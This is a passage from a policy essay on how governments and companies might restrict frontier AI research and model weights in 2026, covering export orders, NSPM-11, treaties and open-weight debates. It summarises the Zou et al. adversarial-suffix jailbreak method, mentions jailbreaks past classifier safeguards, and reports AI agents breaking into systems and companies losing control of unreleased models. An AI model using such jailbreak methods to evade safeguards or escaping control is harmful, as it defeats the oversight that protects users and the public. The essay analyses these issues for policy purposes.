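The classifiers have a deliberate margin of error. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of attack programs, as well as ambiguous ones, such as searching for security flaws, and some that are probably harmless but resemble the others. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A minor jailbreak may therefore get a user past the block on requests in the margin without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic says this is true of every jailbreak reported by the end of June.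 Because of the margin, the model also refuses to help some honest programmers.

The June dispute exposed a gap in this arrangement, because companies and officials had no agreed way of judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic and several partners have started to draft one. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what other available tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
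- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can others find the technique?

The first question resembles the Corson panel's test of whether an adversary has another source. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on it, so the company is proposing a measure that would have favoured it in June. That is no reason to reject the measure, but someone other than Anthropic should do the scoring.

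A company knows its product better than any official, and it can change its own restrictions quickly and draw them narrowly. But it can also relax those restrictions when a competitor catches up. Outsiders who are refused access have no right to appeal, and a hospital's security team may need Mythos as much as a large technology firm does. Anthropic itself asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

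### NSPM-11 and government contracts

On 5 June, between the executive order and the letter, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memo's use of contracts to control suppliers. No company may disable or materially change a system in service without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. They must also bring in several competing suppliers so that none becomes indispensable.

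Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official who wrote that part of the Council on Foreign Relations assessment, sees this as the policy of a customer that cannot build the product itself. In 1985 a federal agency could settle questions of secrecy when it awarded a research grant. NSPM-11 also relies on government money, but the company has already done the research by the time it is paid. A contract can secure testing, protection against theft and continuity of service, but it gives the government a say over what the company publishes or sells to others only if the company agrees to that too.

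### China considers limits of its own

American restrictions accomplish little if a foreign rival gives away something equally good. By July 2026 there were signs that China might stop giving away its best models. A column in Business Standard cites reports that China's commerce ministry had met major technology companies to discuss export bans on their best models. According to a Reuters report cited in the column, officials also wanted to limit who could invest in AI start-ups and had ordered Moonshot to seek approval before taking foreign venture capital. Some months earlier, Chinese legal scholars had discussed a law that would let the government confine leading models to the domestic market or withhold them altogether.

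These were only discussions. By Raschka's calculation, Moonshot still had the best open model in the world in early December, so any limits had evidently not stopped Chinese developers from publishing strong weights. A ban would make American controls more effective by closing the main alternative source. It would also hurt defenders who depend on Chinese open models, as Hugging Face did when its systems were attacked. The column's writer thinks Beijing's willingness to give up a source of influence suggests real security concerns, though he notes that governments have often used such concerns to justify protecting their own industries.

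### Where things stood in December 2026

Congress had not settled who may restrict a model, or how. By August, members had introduced the Remote Access Security Act, a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, none of which appears to have become law. Several senators had also written to the administration with questions about the framework.

The administration had meanwhile moved towards self-regulation. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, outside audits and board oversight among its requirements, and calls the accord a turn away from the scrutiny that the June order had set up. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of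 the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord covers how companies supervise their models and does not specify what they must keep secret.

That week the government made its first known attempt to restrain the companies' research, as opposed to their products. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption that should resist quantum computers. Officials and companies withheld the details. In WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, the head of the internet company Cloudflare says that he had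 been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he could not yet say more.

Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a *New York Times* story based on unnamed sources. They said that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their research on breaking encryption and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this by 4 December.

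If the report is accurate, the NSA has again requested secrecy rather than ordered it, as it did with IBM in the 1970s. Two companies and one small team might keep a secret this way for a while, but IBM's secret lasted partly because few outsiders suspected it existed. This time the government had to announce that a discovery existed to persuade people to replace their encryption, so other researchers with capable models now know there is something to find.

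## Arguments for atomic-style control and for open research

If the *New York Times* report is right, the NSA could only ask OpenAI and Anthropic to stop some of their cryptography research. Several writers want governments to have firmer power over AI research, often citing the atomic precedent. Hardly any ask for the full born secret doctrine. Mark and Scher, who favour classifying AI research, come closest. Others want better-guarded company laboratories, a worldwide ban on certain research, or federal examiners like those for nuclear power.

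Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes such secrecy, said on a podcast in December 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him the government took whole areas of physics out of public research during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. This is his account of a private conversation, and the administration's published AI policies contain no such plan.

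### Staying ahead of China, or stopping the research

Secrecy can serve two different aims. Some people want the United States to stay ahead of China, so they want American research to continue without Chinese researchers learning from it. Others think the research itself could end in catastrophe and want it to stop in both countries.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed safety tests that could block a model, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. He rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar replied the same evening that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national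 emergency'*, a bill from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently prohibit superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human abilities in most respects, and executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison. Such a ban does not depend on secrecy, though its supporters might still want to keep existing methods away from countries that had not joined.

Protecting a lead over China can conflict with enforcing a ban in both countries, because the government has to hide a laboratory's work from China to protect the lead, but a ban requires each government to let the other check what its laboratories are doing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty to enforce such a ban. They concede that it would give up the American lead and that inspections might leak sensitive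 information.

The aims overlap in one respect, because a country with a lead can slow down for a while without falling behind. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. On that estimate, even perfect protection of today's lead would allow only a short pause.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down training methods

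The best-known argument for secrecy about methods is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that can do the work of AI researchers is plausible by about 2027, and the country that has it first will gain a decisive military advantage.
2. Much of that advantage will come from training methods, which could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten to a hundred times larger.
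3. The leading companies are discovering those methods now, and guard them so badly that Chinese intelligence can take them.
4. The companies therefore need the security of a secret defence programme immediately, and only the government can help them achieve it.

Aschenbrenner cited the wartime graphite measurement as an example of a single withheld result that mattered. He wanted researchers to undergo strict vetting and work in secure rooms, and data centres to be cut off from outside networks. He also expected the government to take a leading role in a national project by 2027 or 2028. His proposal would put very high walls around a few companies, but he did not ask for a law that would make a university researcher's independent discovery secret.

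The obvious objection is that researchers who cannot talk freely will work more slowly, so the United States could lose its lead. Aschenbrenner replied that a company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown alone will lose ground to its competitors, but the country gains if all of them accept it, because it is better off making 90 percent of the progress in secret than making all of it and having China steal it.

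Aschenbrenner's 10 percent slowdown is an illustration, but his argument depends on its size. In the simplified model from the earlier discussion of leads, secrecy that halved what the follower learns from the leader eventually doubled the gap between them. If the same secrecy also slows the leader by 10 percent, the gap grows by only 60 percent. If it slows the leader by 25 percent, the gap does not grow, and the leader has made less progress. Nobody has measured the real slowdown, and the model's numbers are invented, but based on them it seems that Aschenbrenner's case could survive a modest loss of speed but would fail with a large one.

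He also predicted that key American breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. No public evidence shows that China stole an American company's most important methods in that time, though successful spying seldom becomes public. The most obvious example, DeepSeek's rapid answer to OpenAI's o1, does not fit his explanation well. Vetting OpenAI's staff would not have stopped DeepSeek from finding the method by itself, or from learning it, as OpenAI suspected, from the outputs of a product that anyone could buy. DeepSeek then published its own account of the method, so an American secrecy rule would now protect little of it.

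The government has not created the national project. In June 2026, however, its export order briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign engineers from the company's newest models, one of the harsher measures such a project might involve.

### Keeping weights from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, were more worried about the spread of finished models. They argued that advanced AI could help a small group make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Someone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. They concluded that governments should track advanced chips and keep the weights of the most dangerous models away from terrorists, as they do with fissile material.

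The United States and China could share this aim, since neither wants terrorists to have such weapons. It also requires less secrecy than Aschenbrenner's does. Hendrycks and his colleagues opposed a crash programme to build superintelligence because they expected a frightened rival to sabotage it. They thought the threat of sabotage could restrain both sides, a condition they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Their strategy calls for excellent security for model weights, but it would work worse if governments could hide entire AI programmes from one another, because a country cannot threaten a project it does not know about.

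Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who helped write a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, gives some support for focusing control on model weights. He expects that an attack causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. As he explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), developers of closed models can filter requests and monitor users as well as train the model to refuse. Most of these safeguards are lost once someone outside the company runs the weights on their own machine. Casper's forecast is untested, but this technical difference between open and closed models is well established.

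Critics can answer that Chinese companies already give away the weights of models only months behind the frontier, so American security protects nothing for long. Defenders of the strategy can accept this and still value the delay, especially if software companies or vaccine makers use it to prepare. Their case is weaker when an American company wants to publish its own weights, because better security wouldn't prevent that and the government would have to forbid the release.

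Nuclear analogies can also lead away from secrecy. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also proposes domestic regulation and an American-led partnership between allied governments and companies, whose last planned phase is agreements with adversaries. His plan starts with an allied lead, which he hopes to use later to negotiate those agreements. Countries that the partnership had excluded for years might well doubt the offer.

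### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue human goals, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They say a halt has to be worldwide because any country left out would carry on. Controls on chips alone would not be enough, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. They conclude that the United States and China should lead a treaty that limits both large training runs and research that brings superintelligence closer, possibly for decades.

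Their evidence for the 10 percent is mostly expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is alarming for any technology, but most respondents put the chance below 10 percent, and the question assumed that such AI would arrive.

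The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 500 times the upper limit to train Grok 4. The training run for DeepSeek's R1 also exceeded that limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility, so Princeton's cluster of 300 would need inspectors. People could keep using existing models.

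Article VIII of the draft treaty, which covers research, cites the Atomic Energy Act, the closest any of these proposals comes to atomic law. But the 1946 act let cleared people continue secret weapons research for the government, while the treaty would monitor some of the research it covers and stop the rest, including the government's own. It would be harsher than the "born secret" doctrine for people in the banned fields, but it would leave most other science alone.

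Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 methods governments could use to tell whether anyone was breaking such a ban. Some are familiar, such as whistleblower rewards, search warrants and interviews with researchers. Others would change daily life in a laboratory. AI programs would check all of its code for forbidden work, inspectors would have permanent desks there, and researchers would submit plans before starting and papers before publishing. Governments might also run sting operations to catch scientists willing to join a secret project. Scher treats all these methods as candidates for study and expects some to prove undesirable.

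He also describes the main difficulty, which is detecting small-scale research. About half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft treaty would let a researcher own twice that many chips without monitoring.

Scher replies that many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, and that testing them properly takes enough computing power to be noticeable. The number of people who can advance the frontier is also limited, probably to tens of thousands. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. His reply seems convincing about large companies, but much less so about a state with a hidden data centre.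 It may also weaken as AI systems take over research, since programs are easier to copy and hide than scientists.

Scher does not try to specify which research a treaty should ban. In 1946, senators gave up trying to separate basic science from technical information because they could not find a clear line between them. A treaty would have to draw a similar line in AI research, where the same mathematics improves both a chatbot and a possible superintelligence.

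Some people who want a halt think it can avoid this problem. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human proposes a hard cap on the computing power used to train a model and a limit on how fast it can run. Aguirre, a physicist, thinks this could probably prevent runaway superintelligence, though it might allow some dangerous systems. If he is right, a halt needs no restrictions on ideas. The example of Kimi K2.5 counts against him, since governments would have to keep lowering the cap as methods improved.

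### Nuclear safety without nuclear secrecy

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short, unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposes to treat AI as the country treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Federal agencies would have six months to define and publish hazard levels for models, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models, and check the safeguards against misuse and theft. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

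The paper does not propose classifying research. Its models are the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biology laboratories, both of which are public. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a building holds, and AI has no equally good measure of danger. The laboratory levels are a better precedent because experts assign them by judging the organism and the procedure, rather than relying on a single number.

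Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, also asks for binding federal safety standards in its August blueprint, with government examiners checking compliance. Accredited private inspectors could help later, once there was a market for them that companies could not capture. Under either plan, companies could keep their training methods private as long as they showed them to the examiners.

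### The case for leaving weights open

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, argued against restricting open weights for the time being in a report ordered by President Biden. The NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Because restrictions would also hurt research and competition, it recommended that the government hold off, collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

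Waiting for evidence is risky because nobody can withdraw a published model. But the government need not wait for a disaster. Open models lag behind closed ones, so tests of the best closed models show in advance what anyone will soon be able to download. Cyber capability roughly followed this pattern in 2026, from Mythos in April to the GLM-5.3 experiment with Firefox in October.

Federal policy has kept NTIA's permissive approach to open models but neglected some of the monitoring it called for. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that any regulations would have to come from Congress. The voluntary review reportedly exempts American open-weight models.

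In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They also think the model is usually the wrong place to stop misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, while an email filter can check the sender's address and the link. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies would require increasingly intrusive enforcement as training became cheaper, and would leave everyone dependent on companies whose failures would affect all their customers. They therefore want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks.

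Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is quite convincing for fraud, and for software whose owners install updates quickly. It is much weaker for biology, where developing a vaccine and vaccinating a population takes far longer than releasing a virus. The Firefox experiment falls in between, since the attacker only has to act before the update is installed. They could fairly reply that restricting access to models also deprives defenders of them, as Hugging Face found during the attack on its systems.

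Other sceptics come from outside computer science. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have spent their careers on environmental policy, accepts that AI can do terrible damage without being conscious or autonomous. The writers have found that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping measures than the alarm suggests. They admit to having no special knowledge of AI, so their view rests on a pattern from other fields, but one of their examples, nuclear power, did get special laws and inspectors.

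### Hidden dangers and concentrated power

Open research lets outsiders find flaws that the developer missed or would rather not disclose. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open-weight models to search for strings of apparently meaningless characters that made a model ignore its safeguards. Many of the strings also worked on closed commercial models such as ChatGPT, though hardly ever on one of Anthropic's. The search required open weights because the researchers had to calculate how each character changed the model's answer. They told the companies before publishing, but after publication anyone could use the technique, including on open models that nobody could fix.

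In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer, ARI (2026) published a letter to the Senate from a coalition that ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories complain that companies have not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers have any "meaningful insight into what these models can do". They want mandatory independent audits. Their complaint is about hidden dangers, and addressing it would not require a company to publish a training recipe.

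Supporters of secrecy can therefore answer that a few trusted people should see what the public does not. Amodei wants evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", which would probably catch some dangers that outsiders limited to a chat window would miss. But a small team can check only so much, and it may not be free to share what it finds. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, its testing centre, to stop publishing assessments. CAISI later published its study of GLM-5.2, so any such instruction probably allowed reports on foreign models.

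Secrecy also gives power to those with access. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to a proposal for licensing frontier models. He wrote that a powerful model is a general-purpose machine, so no developer can release it in full and guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If regulators demand that guarantee, he argued, a few companies will keep the full model and everyone else will get a narrow service. If most information then passes through such services, those companies will be able to shape what people believe.

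Howard's warning about influence is still speculative, but the unequal access is real. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations approved for early use of restricted models, with no published criteria for choosing them. However, the companies closed most of their best models for commercial reasons before any government asked them to, and those models would stay closed if governments chose not to impose controls. Howard's argument therefore applies to publishers of open weights, whose models give other people an alternative.

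### Public thresholds and secret tests

De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that governments may reasonably review models with advanced hacking abilities before release, but she objects to secret rules. For decades the export regulations openly listed encryption key lengths and computer speeds, so companies could work out their obligations, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She wants governments to do the same for AI by publishing a description of the abilities that trigger a review and keeping the tests secret.

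She adds several protections. A review would have a fixed maximum length, and after that the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. The company would get written reasons, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different authority. The public would learn how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided.

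The encryption precedent is less reassuring than De Mooy suggests. The 40-bit limit was public and predictable, but it became outdated. Companies also chose the key length and knew it in advance, whereas AI developers don't choose exactly how well a model will hack and may find out only after training. De Mooy wants companies to know before a training run ends whether they face a review, and computing power is almost the only relevant quantity they know by then.

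She recognises that computing power is a poor measure of danger, partly because further training can add abilities with little extra computing. She would use it only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do and regular updates to the criteria. This would still miss a small model that was unexpectedly good at hacking, unless the developer reported it. A developer could also know that it faced a review but not whether it would pass, which is probably unavoidable if the tests are secret.

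Reviews before release do not settle who may use a model afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that company safety policies and compute thresholds mostly govern what developers do and rarely specify which customers may have access to a dangerous ability. It proposes access tiers based on the same thresholds and evaluations. Tiers would spare ordinary users a complete shutdown like the one in June, but only if companies could check who their customers were. Anthropic could not check even their nationality in time.

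### Guarded weights and open papers

Another compromise would put strict security around unreleased weights and leave scientific papers unrestricted. The reasoning is that a company can guard its weights, but other good researchers would often find the methods in the papers anyway.

Aschenbrenner would object that this guards the less valuable secret, at least while a method can give a rival the equivalent of a much larger cluster. Whether he is right depends on how long methods stay secret. He has a good case if rivals need two years to rediscover the typical breakthrough. But if they need four months, as with the reasoning models, publication does little harm, and the advantages of criticism and shared tools probably outweigh it. The reasoning models are only one prominent example, which is not enough to show how long methods typically stay secret.

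A rule that leaves papers open also does not make companies write any, so university researchers would benefit more directly.

Securing model weights is fairly uncontroversial as long as the developer wants to keep them private. It doesn't help when an American company decides to publish the weights of a frontier model. The government would then have to forbid publication, pay the company to wait, or allow publication and prepare for the consequences.
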